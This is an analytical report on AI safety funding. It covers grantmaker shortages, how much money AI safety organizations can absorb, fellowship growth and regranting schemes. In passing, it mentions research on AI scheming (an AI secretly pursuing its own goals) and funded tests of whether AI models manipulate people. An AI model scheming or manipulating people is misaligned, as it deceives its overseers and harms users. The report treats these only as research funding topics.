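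Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a manager who could move $13 million a year alone has to spend a fifth of the year supervising a weaker hire. The manager then moves $2.6 million less. If the hire moves $5 million, much less than the average investigator, the team still gains $2.4 million a year. A funder with plenty of money should therefore make the hire unless the new person's grants are much worse, the supervision takes far more time, or mediocre staff gradually lower the quality of the whole organization. Mendel's worry about long-term effects may refer to problems like this last one, but he gave no evidence of their size.

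### Seniority and the shortage of managers

Alexander's complaint drew on an earlier exchange in which he had asked Hazell why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for effective altruist charities. Hazell answered that Coefficient Giving had little trouble attracting such people. He thought it was much harder to find people with perhaps six or more years of work experience who cared about AI safety and could manage others, set a strategy and build a team. He added that Coefficient Giving had probably also made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

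Muehlhauser partly disagreed, writing that specialist and senior jobs often require experience but that people can become generalist grantmakers straight from university. He named four people his team had hired at that stage, including Hazell, and said all had moved a lot of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months. Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Julian Hazell* supports the example. Before joining in 2023, Hazell had been a research assistant and summer fellow at a governance research center and had worked for an organization that promotes charitable giving.

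Hazell's and Muehlhauser's views were closer than they first seemed. Hazell clarified that grantmakers need not be senior, although being bright isn't enough. Muehlhauser said his organization could take on only so many early-career people before it needed more managers. Both therefore thought that a shortage of experienced people limited how many beginners a funder could use.

The economist Edith Penrose described a similar limit in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). She argued that a firm cannot simply buy a management team, because managers become effective partly by working together in that firm. Existing managers have to train and supervise new ones while also running the current business, so their capacity limits how much the firm can grow in a given period. According to *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, a firm that keeps growing too fast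 becomes less efficient, so a firm with foresight usually slows down after a period of rapid growth, a pattern researchers call the Penrose effect.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each member of a three-person team of investigators can train one newcomer every 18 months, and that newcomers can then train others. The team grows from three trained investigators to six after 18 months and 12 after three years. If training takes a third of each trainer's time and a newcomer in training does a third as much work as an experienced investigator, the six people together do only as much work in the first 18 months as the original three would have done alone. If one of the original three leaves at the start, the team has eight trained investigators after three years rather than 12.

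The team in this example quadruples in three years, while Coefficient Giving's program staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5. If most newcomers became useful as quickly as the four people Muehlhauser named, training time alone probably doesn't explain the slower growth. Departures, the hiring bar and Muehlhauser's decision to delay hiring must also have slowed it.

Penrose's theory implies that hiring more managers, as one commenter thought Muehlhauser should, would not quickly relieve a shortage, because new managers have to learn how the organization works from managers who are already too busy. Firms sometimes try to get around this by buying another company along with its managers. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini Paioni et al., 2026) found that such purchases at first reduced the buyer's growth from its own resources, but that the effect became positive over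 time. A funder that recruited a whole team from another foundation might also have to wait for the benefit, though evidence about companies can only suggest this.

A funder can also hire people to take other work off its managers. In November 2025, *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025) advertised for several chiefs of staff to work with the leaders of the catastrophic risk teams. A chief of staff can handle planning and hiring without first becoming an expert investigator, so hiring one may free managers' time sooner than hiring another manager would.

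### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund tried to avoid the difficulty of hiring full-time experts by relying on people with other jobs. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, who was stepping down as chair, wrote that the fund's managers generally worked on it three to ten hours a week. She also wrote that EA Funds, which ran it and several other funds, had only one full-time employee.

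This worked well enough while the fund was small. In 2020, it received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. At that volume, ten managers working five hours a week would have had about three hours for each application, including meetings and administration.

The fund became slow and unreliable. From January 2022 to April 2023, half of applicants waited more than 29 days for a response, and a few waited much longer. Bergal apologized to applicants and changed the form to warn that the fund might miss their deadlines. She thought the part-time arrangement was a basic cause, since the managers had no formal supervisor and their main jobs came first. But she had also replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, which required managers to work more regular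 hours. The collapse of FTX then brought in more applicants and made each decision harder.

High turnover made matters worse. At least five regular managers left during Bergal's time at the fund, generally to focus on other work. She found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been at the fund. By that rule, an application handled by someone with three months' experience took about four times as much of her time as one handled by someone with a year's. This is close to the limit Penrose described, because each replacement took up time that Bergal could have spent on other applications.

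Bergal had trouble recruiting grantmakers, especially for technical AI alignment. Candidates wanted to focus on their own work, and she was not very persuasive because she was not convinced that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking. A former manager who replied to her thought the fund had recruited from too narrow a pool. The manager believed many people could do the job well, even with less expertise, if the fund hired them full-time and gave them more support.

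The fund began looking for a full-time chair that autumn. It offered a competitive salary and a three-month trial, and applications were due by October 23. On November 21, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported that it had evaluated its first batch of applications but had not finished hiring. It was looking for a leader again after EA Funds became part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism movement. CEA's job advertisement, *Head of the Long-Term Future Fund*, cited a sister fund for animal welfare that had grown from about $3 million to $10 million in one year under full-time leadership. The advertisement was meant to attract applicants, and other things may have helped that fund grow, but the comparison fits Bergal's account of the drawbacks of part-time work.

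### Ways to find more grantmakers

A fellowship lets a funder teach people its methods and observe their judgment before hiring them. In the MATS placement with Coefficient Giving's technical team, fellows help lead grant investigations, interview experts and look for new projects to fund, with about as much freedom as a newly hired grantmaker. The Astra Fellowship, run by the AI safety center Constellation, has also included projects related to grantmaking, and the charity incubator Ambitious Impact runs a training program in philanthropy. In 2026, the person who wrote *What's wrong with grantmaking* was developing an introductory course for BlueDot Impact.

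Fellowships give newcomers access to private documents and experienced colleagues, which a public course can't fully replace. But they take up the time of grantmakers, who are already scarce. Two of the four mentors for the MATS placement, Mendel and Max Nadeau, are grantmakers on the technical team. The placement will increase the team's capacity only if enough fellows later take grantmaking jobs, or do enough useful work during the fellowship, to make up for the time spent mentoring them.

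People who have made grants in other fields need less training in budgets, interviews and references, though they still have to learn about AI safety. 80,000 Hours says an experienced grantmaker from a major foundation may be a strong candidate after learning the basics. AI safety funders have rarely hired such people. In 2025, the head of an advocacy group that several funders had turned down checked the public profiles of AI safety grant staff at five funders. He found nobody who appeared to have made grants at a conventional foundation. Grantmakers from other fields would probably be most useful for reviewing applications and renewals with the help of technical advisers, since identifying gaps in the field requires more knowledge of it.

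A commenter on Muehlhauser's post proposed letting many more people make very small grants and gradually giving larger budgets to those who did well. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reported 77 grants of about the right size, totaling just over $50,000, or about $650 each, mostly for computing. A funder could run a trial on that scale for less than half of one grantmaker's annual salary and would have real decisions to assess. However, choosing who gets a few hundred dollars of computing is poor preparation for deciding whether someone can lead a $5 million organization, and the funder's own staff would still have to judge the results.

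Higher pay is the simplest remedy. In 2023, Open Philanthropy set salaries at the 75th percentile of a survey of large foundations and did not try to match pay at technology companies. When a questioner pointed out that some nonprofits paid technical safety researchers up to about $400,000, Open Philanthropy accepted the comparison and moderately raised the advertised pay for its technical jobs. It later advertised jobs for technical AI safety grantmakers, at several levels of seniority, with salaries of about $126,000 to $287,000.

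Higher pay won't persuade every researcher to become a grantmaker, since Mendel's main explanation for their reluctance was that they like research. It may also draw people from organizations that need them just as much. Sharp wrote in *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (December 2026) that funders with new AI wealth were seeking staff from nonprofits and were willing to pay far more than those nonprofits could. If AI safety funders recruit this way, they may approve grants faster but leave their grantees with fewer people able to use the money.

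## How much money AI safety organizations can absorb

An AI safety organization that receives twice the money it planned for can't do twice as much work the next month. It has to decide which jobs to add, advertise them, test and interview candidates, and wait for the people it picks to leave their old jobs. Experienced staff then have to find time to train the new hires, as they do at funders. Until then, much of the extra money sits unspent in the organization's account.

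Supervision seems to be the tightest limit. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, the program that trains AI safety researchers. Many talented junior people wanted to enter the field, but technical organizations lacked senior researchers to guide them, even where they had money to hire. These organizations therefore chose people who could work almost alone from the start. Because they could not risk a bad hire, they relied on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate. Some interviewees thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

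MATS has an interest in showing that the field needs more training, and Teichman summarized impressions rather than counting answers. He also found exceptions among larger organizations, some of which had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

### A simple model

A rough formula gives the extra money an organization could use well in a year:

Extra useful spending = current staff × feasible growth rate × yearly cost per person + spending that needs few staff

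An organization's feasible growth rate is the fastest it can add people while the newest hires still do enough good to meet the funder's bar. Spending that needs few staff includes computing power, purchased services such as polling, and reserves.

Suppose a lab has 30 people, five of them managers. If each manager can take on two or three new people a year, the lab can hire about 12 and grow by 40 percent. At $300,000 each for salary, taxes, office space and support, the new hires cost $3.6 million a year. Another $1.5 million for compute brings the total to $5.1 million. These figures are illustrative, and the total overstates how much the lab's spending would grow in the first year. If the hires arrive evenly over the year, they cost only half as much in that year, or $1.8 million, and if three people leave, three of the 12 hires replace them.

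The lab could also accept another $4.5 million as a reserve to cover six months of its current staff costs, for a total of $9.6 million. A reserve lets a lab offer secure jobs, but the money funds no research while it is held. If the lab grew by 40 percent again the next year, the added staff and compute would cost about $15 million over the two years, so a lab that can't use $10 million in one year may easily use it in two.

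The same formula works for the whole field. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025, growth of roughly 40 percent a year. Marcus Abramovitch's figure of 1,400 for 2026 extends McAleese's estimates. The table shows what different growth rates would mean for spending, again assuming $300,000 per person and excluding compute and other spending that needs few staff.

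| Growth in one year | Hires at a 30-person lab | Their yearly cost | Hires in a field of 1,400 | Their yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6 | $1.8 million | 280 | $84 million |
| 40 percent | 12 | $3.6 million | 560 | $168 million |
| 100 percent | 30 | $9 million | 1,400 | $420 million |

At this cost, $1 billion would pay about 3,300 people for a year, more than twice Abramovitch's estimate of the workforce. A field of 1,400 growing by 40 percent a year would take about three and a half years to add that many people. At 21 percent, the long-run trend McAleese found for technical staff, it would take more than six years.

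Manifund's totals imply that funders will give about $1.3 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. In the model, new staff account for only $168 million of that. Some of the difference comes from multi-year grants, which give grantees time to grow. Either the rest pays for compute and other purchases, or the model's inputs are too low.

The workforce figure is uncertain. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker "cb" said McAleese had undercounted staff at AI companies and missed academics doing relevant work. A researcher at one university center said it had about 18 technical staff, while McAleese had counted ten. But a researcher at another center thought only about a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on the risks in question. If the true workforce is 3,000, 40 percent growth would absorb $360 million, still far less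 than the increase in giving.

The estimated cost per person may also be too low. A contractor who mapped the field for MATS in spring 2026 counted 34 employees at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, and thought it probably had more than $20 million a year (*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*). Twenty million dollars would be almost $600,000 per employee. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for about 1,700 people, which is still more than Abramovitch's figure for the whole field.

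### Compute and other purchases

Buying compute is the easiest way for an organization to spend more without hiring anyone. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute for its summer 2026 program, and is offering a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of compute for summer 2027. With 120 fellows, the new terms would cost about $1.9 million more per cohort, with compute accounting for three-quarters of the increase. The extra money may improve the fellows' research, but it won't increase the number of fellows MATS trains.

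Researchers still have to design the experiments and interpret the results. A fellow's $24,000 for about 12 weeks is roughly $100,000 a year. At that rate, funding all 600 technical workers in McAleese's 2025 estimate would cost about $60 million a year. To absorb $1 billion a year, each would need around $1.7 million of compute. A team that trains large models could use that much, but many researchers probably couldn't.

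AI agents may let experienced researchers use far more compute. Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that their work had completely changed in three years and they were moving toward agents that build entire software features. Senior engineers used these tools much better than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. If they are right, a lab will be able to spend more on research without hiring many juniors, but it will depend even more on the senior people it already struggles to find.

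Existing teams can also use modest sums for specific tasks almost immediately. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling just under $1.2 million. The largest, $500,000, went to the safety nonprofit FAR.AI for tests of whether AI models manipulate people, which it was developing for European regulators. Another $200,000 paid for a six-month task force on manipulation at Apart Research, and $63,000 paid for a public dashboard of test results. Founders Pledge wanted the European regulators to have the tests before those regulators gained new powers in August.

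The five grants averaged about $230,000. A funder would need to make more than 4,000 grants of that size to give away $1 billion, far more than its investigators could handle.

### How MATS grew

MATS has grown faster than most organizations in the field. Its first cohort had five fellows. The tenth, in summer 2026, was the largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS. The number of fellows grew by an average of about 42 percent from one cohort to the next. A research lab would find this hard to match because it has to keep employing the people it hires, while MATS fellows leave after a few months unless they get an extension.

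MATS has far more applicants than places. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS used language models to reject clearly unsuitable applications and to score others. In the final stage, 1,059 people applied to particular mentors or research groups, which ranked them. About 120 people received offers, roughly one in 18 applicants or one in nine finalists, and 108 accepted.

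Mentors are harder to find. At the 2026 ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor, doubling the cohort would require another 100 mentors. Many mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or independent labs, and MATS can't easily hire them away from the jobs that make them useful as mentors. It can pay for research managers, who help fellows plan their projects and may allow each mentor to take on more fellows. The benefit would depend partly on how many of the roughly 940 finalists without offers could do good research, and MATS has not published an estimate.

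An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, more than the entire workforce in Abramovitch's estimate. Some people complete more than one fellowship and others take jobs at AI companies, but safety organizations that grow by 40 percent a year still can't hire nearly this many. Training more beginners will therefore do little to raise research spending unless someone can supervise them afterward.

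The share of MATS alumni working in AI safety or security was 80 percent for those who graduated before 2025 and is 75 percent for those who graduated before 2026. The difference is at most weak evidence that jobs have become scarcer, because the newer group includes people who may still be looking for work or finishing their research.

### Experienced staff and competition from AI companies

AI companies also want to hire the people best able to supervise others, and nonprofits can't match the shares those companies may offer. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires.

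The companies also offer work that doesn't exist elsewhere. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy after more than six years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. The funder could have raised his salary but had no such model for him to work on.

Paying each of 1,400 workers an extra $100,000 would absorb $140 million a year. Higher pay would produce more useful work only if it brought in people from outside the field or kept people who would otherwise have left. If nonprofits just bid against each other for the same senior researchers, funders would pay more for roughly the same research.

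Researchers who join companies can still help the rest of the field, as some do by mentoring MATS fellows. Some company employees may also become rich enough to take a nonprofit job at almost any salary. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, so it is too early to know how many will move to nonprofits.

Growing organizations also need experienced managers outside research. A head of operations sets up the hiring, payroll and financial systems that a larger staff requires, and a vacancy in that role can prevent a lab from hiring several researchers. These jobs often attract many applicants, but few have management experience and also know AI safety well. Most of the field's training programs select for research ability. Teichman found growing demand for people who could run projects across organizations and help researchers work better, especially in governance.

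Evidence from other fields suggests that nonprofits can sometimes absorb large gifts better than donors expect. The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given more than $26 billion in large, unrestricted gifts since 2019, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). In a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, 90 percent of recipients reported benefits such as stronger finances, larger programs and less staff burnout. These results are self-reported and don't show how much good each extra dollar did. Many recipients were also established charities that could hire from a broad pool of workers. Still, if AI safety groups are chronically short of reserves and support staff, they may be able to use more money than a count of research vacancies would imply.

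### Five organizations and $10 million each

Scott Alexander and Luke Muehlhauser discussed these questions in relation to particular organizations in May 2026. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Alexander named five: Palisade Research, Apollo Research and METR, which all test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behavior; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He called these examples a proof of concept that he had not thought through.

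Alexander also compared Coefficient Giving with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for which he has sometimes evaluated grants. SFF temporarily hires people who know the community. They spend a month or two evaluating applicants and direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that either this works and is easy, in which case Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or it is too hard to do well, in which case SFF is doing harm and should stop. He could not see how SFF could be useful if Coefficient Giving was still begging for grantmakers and these groups still lacked funds.

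Muehlhauser's four reasons for such gaps can reconcile these facts, but the remedy depends on the reason. A group that wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving needs another donor. A group whose next project falls below the funding bar needs a better use for the money or a funder with a lower bar. More investigators would directly help only groups that are waiting in the queue or that found new uses for money soon after their last grant.

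Muehlhauser also suggested that Alexander might not have heard about a large grant Coefficient Giving had just approved. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year. That fits the explanation that its staff can't keep rechecking recent grantees, but it doesn't prove it.

Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving was happy to fund many of SFF's grantees generously. He doubted some others because of things he knew about them, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same decisions. As far as he knew, almost all of SFF's grants went to people who had applied, whereas his own team was turning to projects that nobody had proposed. SFF's quick method could therefore work well for existing organizations without getting such projects started.

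The two men also applied different standards. Alexander asked only whether an extra $10 million would do more good than harm in Coefficient Giving's own judgment, which is a lower standard than its funding bar.

Under the simple model, $10 million would strain the smaller groups. At $300,000 per person, it would pay 33 people for a year. In McAleese's 2025 list, METR had 31 staff, Apollo 19 and Palisade six. METR would have had to double in size, and Palisade to grow more than sixfold, to spend the whole sum on new staff in one year. All three may have grown since, and they could spend part of the money on compute or spread it over several years. With $10 million, MATS could fund stipends and compute for about 230 more fellows on its new terms, but it would need around 190 more mentors to keep its current ratio of mentors to fellows.

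Alexander was probably right that some of these groups could use more money well, particularly if they received it over several years. His examples are weaker evidence that the field could quickly absorb a billion dollars, since five grants of $10 million would be only 5 percent of that. Muehlhauser's reply also leaves out how often each reason applied. Quick additional payments to trusted groups would close many of the gaps if most were due to the queue or to recent grants, but if most of the proposed spending fell below the bar, more investigators would change little.

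A commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which reason applied to each organization. SFF could then support groups that only needed a second donor and examine more closely those that Coefficient Giving doubted. Some of this information is private, but even totals for each reason would help settle the argument.

### Work that nobody applies to do

Giving established groups more money would leave many gaps unfilled. In late 2025, Muehlhauser wrote that perhaps most activities that would help the world handle transformative AI had no significant project behind them. He said this was mainly because Coefficient Giving and other funders received no promising applications for most of this work. His examples included software to protect AI models from theft, tools to detect dangerous AI behavior in everyday use, ways to verify international AI treaties, and policy work in important countries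 that funders had neglected.

The model multiplies current staff, and an organization that doesn't exist has none. A funder has to find a founder or persuade an existing group to start a new line of work, because approving grants faster can't make a nonexistent organization grow. Muehlhauser also expected trouble finding enough qualified recruiters for the founder search, and Coefficient Giving offered $5,000 for a successful referral.

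Muehlhauser acknowledged in May 2026 that a lack of founders was a separate limit on this work, but said grantmakers could ease it by searching longer. He said much of his team's success had come from finding people outside its immediate networks. This is the best reason to think that hiring grantmakers can raise absorptive capacity as well as speed up approvals. But he was recruiting on both occasions, and he didn't report how many searches had failed.

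The field may discourage founders because starting an organization is risky and often brings little more pay or prestige than research. Incubators also tend to look for the credibility that comes from a research career, although good researchers don't always make good managers. There is little direct evidence of a founder shortage, however, because incubators haven't published figures on how many promising founders they find or turn away.

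Many people start AI safety projects. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes many websites that say AI safety is important and give contact details but show no other sign of activity. The contractor thought one of these projects might be working quietly, so a bare website doesn't prove that a project has failed. The greater shortage may be of people who can turn a first idea into an organization with staff and a useful program.

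Aaron Scher doubted that active grantmaking works well. He considered four situations, based on whether money was plentiful and whether there were many strong applicants, and thought AI safety had plenty of money but few strong applicants. He suggested that funders in that situation might do better to expand ordinary training and community programs than to design organizations and search for people to run them. Another commenter agreed that the evidence for active grantmaking was unclear, but pointed to possible successes, including research organizations set up by the nonprofit Convergent Research.

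MATS's record gives some support to Scher's alternative. The program reports that 10 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety startups, and by autumn 2026 it described its purpose as training founders as well as researchers. A training program can therefore produce new organizations without a funder planning each one. But its graduates choose their own projects, which may not include the treaty verification or security work that Muehlhauser's team wants. A founder search takes more staff time per organization and makes most sense for gaps like these.

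### Lobbying and advocacy

Groups that lobby or campaign often say they simply can't raise enough money. In autumn 2025, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* listed groups that donors could support, along with whether each needed funds. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was fundraising. A commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, favored giving more to two other groups, one of which already had funding for most of 2026.

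American law helps explain why these groups can be short of money when foundations have plenty. Charities registered under section 501(c)(3) may do only limited lobbying. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) can lobby much more, but donors generally can't deduct gifts to them from their taxes. As a private foundation, Good Ventures can't pay for political campaigns and faces tight restrictions on funding lobbying, so some of the groups that most want its AI safety money can use little of it.

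Advocacy can also absorb money faster than research. A campaign can buy polling and advertising or hire lobbyists from established firms, none of which requires people who can supervise research. In 2025, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, with a staff of nine, launched an advertising campaign costing at least $100,000. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that the advocacy group Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from donors to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections.

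Advocates point to how much more industry spends. According to one, AI companies and their allies spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) group spent $310,000. This gap makes it plausible that the first few million dollars would have a large effect, but it doesn't show how many votes or laws the money would change. A group seeking money may also have failed to meet a funder's criteria. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, closed in 2025 partly because of its own hiring mistakes, though its supporters also blamed funders for holding advocacy to an unreasonably high standard.

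The shortage isn't universal. Americans for Responsible Innovation has received money from Coefficient Giving and other large funders. Policy groups can grow large when their work suits institutional donors. Groups that rely on unrestricted political money have to find individuals willing to give it, so more grant investigators at a private foundation would do little to help them.

### Spending now to absorb more later

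Organizations can prepare to use money before it arrives, and even a charity that gives out cash may need to. Pollard reported that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, raised investment in 2026 for a supply chain that could provide many more of the mobile phones recipients need to receive payments. AI safety organizations need senior researchers and managers, and developing them takes much longer than supplying phones.

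Training one researcher can take well over a year. Applications for the summer 2026 MATS program closed in January. The main program ended in August, but fellows could apply to extend it by six to 12 months. According to MATS, about 80 percent of those who applied in recent cohorts got an extension. Some fellows therefore won't finish until the summer or autumn of 2027, and most will need several more years of experience before they can lead a team.

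This training may increase how much funders can spend on AI safety. If 75 percent of 120 fellows go on to work in the field at a cost of $300,000 a year each, they can absorb roughly $27 million a year. Their stipends and compute cost a little over $3 million on the 2026 terms, though housing, offices and staff add substantially to that. The increase is smaller if many fellows join AI companies, which don't need grants, or would have entered the field without MATS. It also depends on finding people to supervise them.

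New organizations take longer but can add more capacity. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, runs Apollo Research, which was founded in 2023. In a MATS recruiting notice, he said that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the program. If he is right, two of the five organizations that Alexander thought could each absorb another $10 million in 2026 trace partly to the $250,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019. That effect took seven years, and MATS received much more money in the meantime.

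MATS has been unusually successful, and funders can't know which small projects will grow as it did. Still, because projects take years to grow, the supply of good organizations in 2026 partly reflects what funders supported earlier. A funder that holds back because there are too few strong groups may find the same shortage when it is ready to spend.

Spending ahead is also risky, because the new capacity is useful only if the later money arrives. Before FTX collapsed in 2022, the prospect of its founders' money encouraged people to leave their jobs and start AI safety projects. When that money disappeared, more people were competing for about as much funding as before, and funders became more selective. Organizations that expand because they expect gifts from Anthropic's employees face a similar risk if the company's shares fall before those employees can sell.

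## Regranting and part-time evaluators

Funders who can't hire enough full-time grantmakers can ask people with other jobs to choose grants for them. In regranting, a funder gives each of these people a budget to grant at their own discretion. In other schemes, part-time evaluators rank the proposals and donors decide how closely to follow each ranking. The table covers five such schemes, along with AISTOF, which gives away millions of dollars with about one full-time worker.

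| Scheme | Who controls the money | Who can block a grant | Time to a decision | Pay for outside evaluators | Money moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund regranting | Regrantors | The fund's staff | Usually under 72 hours | Depends on volume and quality of grants | $31 million by mid-June 2022 |
| Manifund regranting | Regrantors | Manifund | Days | No figure | $5.1 million by mid-2026 |
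| SFF main round | Donors, who decide last | SFF's organizers | Months, once a year | No figure | $34 million in 2025 |
| Lightcone Commons | Donors, who decide last | Nobody | Two to five months | 2 percent of the money they direct | $45 million forecast for the first round |
| grantmaking.ai round | One donor, with $100,000 set aside for commenters | Three reviewers | Two to four weeks planned | No figure | $1 million budget |
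| AISTOF | The fund | Its manager | No figure | No outside evaluators | About $15 million in 2025 |

### The Future Fund's experiment

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety and biosecurity. It wanted to learn how to give away large sums, so it tried several methods at once. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), leopold and Beckstead announced a first group of 21 regrantors, who had to come up with their own ideas, deal with the grantees and check their own work. The fund's staff screened each choice for possible harm, conflicts of interest and legal problems, then paid the grantee. They were less likely to approve grants to organizations that effective altruist funders already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things.

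By April the program had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. More than 50 other people had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form. The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. It paid regrantors based on the number and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported projects they had started. Regrantors who did well could also get more money to give away.

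Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, compared regranting with the fund's two other methods.

| Method | Grants and investments | Money | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

Regranting was the method the fund's staff were most excited about. They thought the regrants were about as good as the fund's other grants, and that most went to opportunities they would not otherwise have known about. Regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants and supplied $11 million of its $20 million in AI funding.

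The open call disappointed the fund's staff. It took a lot of their time, and the fund supported 4 percent of the more than 1,700 applications. They had hoped that technology founders new to the field would propose projects, but few did. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, even though much of that time went into setting up the program. The grants that staff chose themselves were good, quick to make, and hard to expand, roughly as they had expected. They had also assumed that other funders would have supported most of the best ones anyway. A fifth of the money in this category went to Longview for its own grantmaking.

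These were the fund's judgments of its own program, made about four months after launch. The staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by dollar value, without deferring to the regrantor. That suggests regrantors wasted little, and that they helped more by finding projects than by judging them differently. But 11 large grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million, so the estimate is weak evidence about the 110 grants of less than $50,000, which totaled only $2 million.

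More than half of the regrantors had made no grants. Others had spent their whole budgets and received more money. The fund planned a fuller review for October, the month before FTX collapsed.

### Manifund's public regrantors

The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private so that people wouldn't change their behavior around them. Manifund, which began regranting in 2023, publishes the names, the amounts and usually the regrantor's reasons. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects by mid-2026. Those grants totaled $5.1 million, about a sixth of what the Future Fund's regrantors had directed in a few months.

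Between April 2025 and June 2026, 14 regrantors made 146 grants and used $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. About three-quarters of the grants were for roughly $10,000 or less. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 of them, worth about $215,000 in total. Several paid for travel to conferences.

The larger grants were more varied. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety research group in Sydney. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research firm Arb, gave $97,000 toward a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI. Forethought, which studies how society might handle superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, more than any other project. Neel Nanda, an AI interpretability researcher, gave $200,000 of that after asking Forethought to apply.

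Regrantors can also depart from their original plans. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research meant to support individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. In December 2025 he instead gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue. He said openly that he hadn't wanted to use the money this way. He only had to explain the change in public, not justify it to a manager as a foundation program officer normally would.

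### How SFF combines its recommenders' judgments

SFF leaves the final decision with its donors. Its temporary recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization, and the estimates usually fall as the grant grows. SFF's software uses these estimates to work out how each recommender would spend any given sum, assigning each dollar in turn to the organization where the recommender thinks it would do the most good.

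The recommenders then meet, vote on which disagreements to discuss and revise their estimates, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website. Donors make similar estimates about the recommenders. For example, a donor might want to follow one recommender for the first million dollars and then divide the next million between two others. The software combines these preferences and simulates the resulting grants.

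Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and helped build the system, told Manifund founder Austin Chen in 2026 that he thought its best feature was that donors decide last. They can see what another million dollars would buy before they commit it, and they can withdraw if the recommenders' reasoning is poor. Every round has included an AI recommender and a simulated one that averages everyone else's judgments.

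The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can give more without adding recommenders because donors decide last. SFF expected one earlier round to distribute $9–21 million and distributed slightly more than that. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reported a total of $34 million, compared with an estimate of $10–20 million, and recommendations in the main 2026 round were more than twice the top of the estimated range. Recommenders' hours may limit how carefully SFF examines applications, but they haven't set a firm limit on how much it gives.

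The process has drawbacks. SFF expects every recommender to at least skim every application in the round. Habryka thought this made no sense, since someone who knows nothing about biosecurity has little to add about a biosecurity project. Chen, who had both applied and helped others apply, called SFF's application the most complicated he had ever seen.

A yearly round is also slow, so SFF lets a group of "speculation grantors" pay some applicants early, then assesses those grants in the main round. In 2026, Habryka said, SFF's organizers stopped all such payments to advocacy groups after about 25 organizations had been led to expect them. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He was about to launch a rival platform and gave the decision as a main reason, so SFF might describe it differently. Still, his account suggests that a scheme's organizers can have a great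 deal of power even when outsiders choose the grants.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka announced the new platform in July 2026. He explained in *Lightcone Commons* that it borrows SFF's method but holds a round every three months, lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, and lets nobody veto anybody else's grants. Evaluators can also recommend organizations that never applied. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, the application has four required sections, which applicants can edit after submitting. First-round applications were due by August 22, and applicants could expect an answer by October 22. Anyone who missed the deadline by a day would wait about five months for an answer. Donors have up to two months to pay after the round ends.

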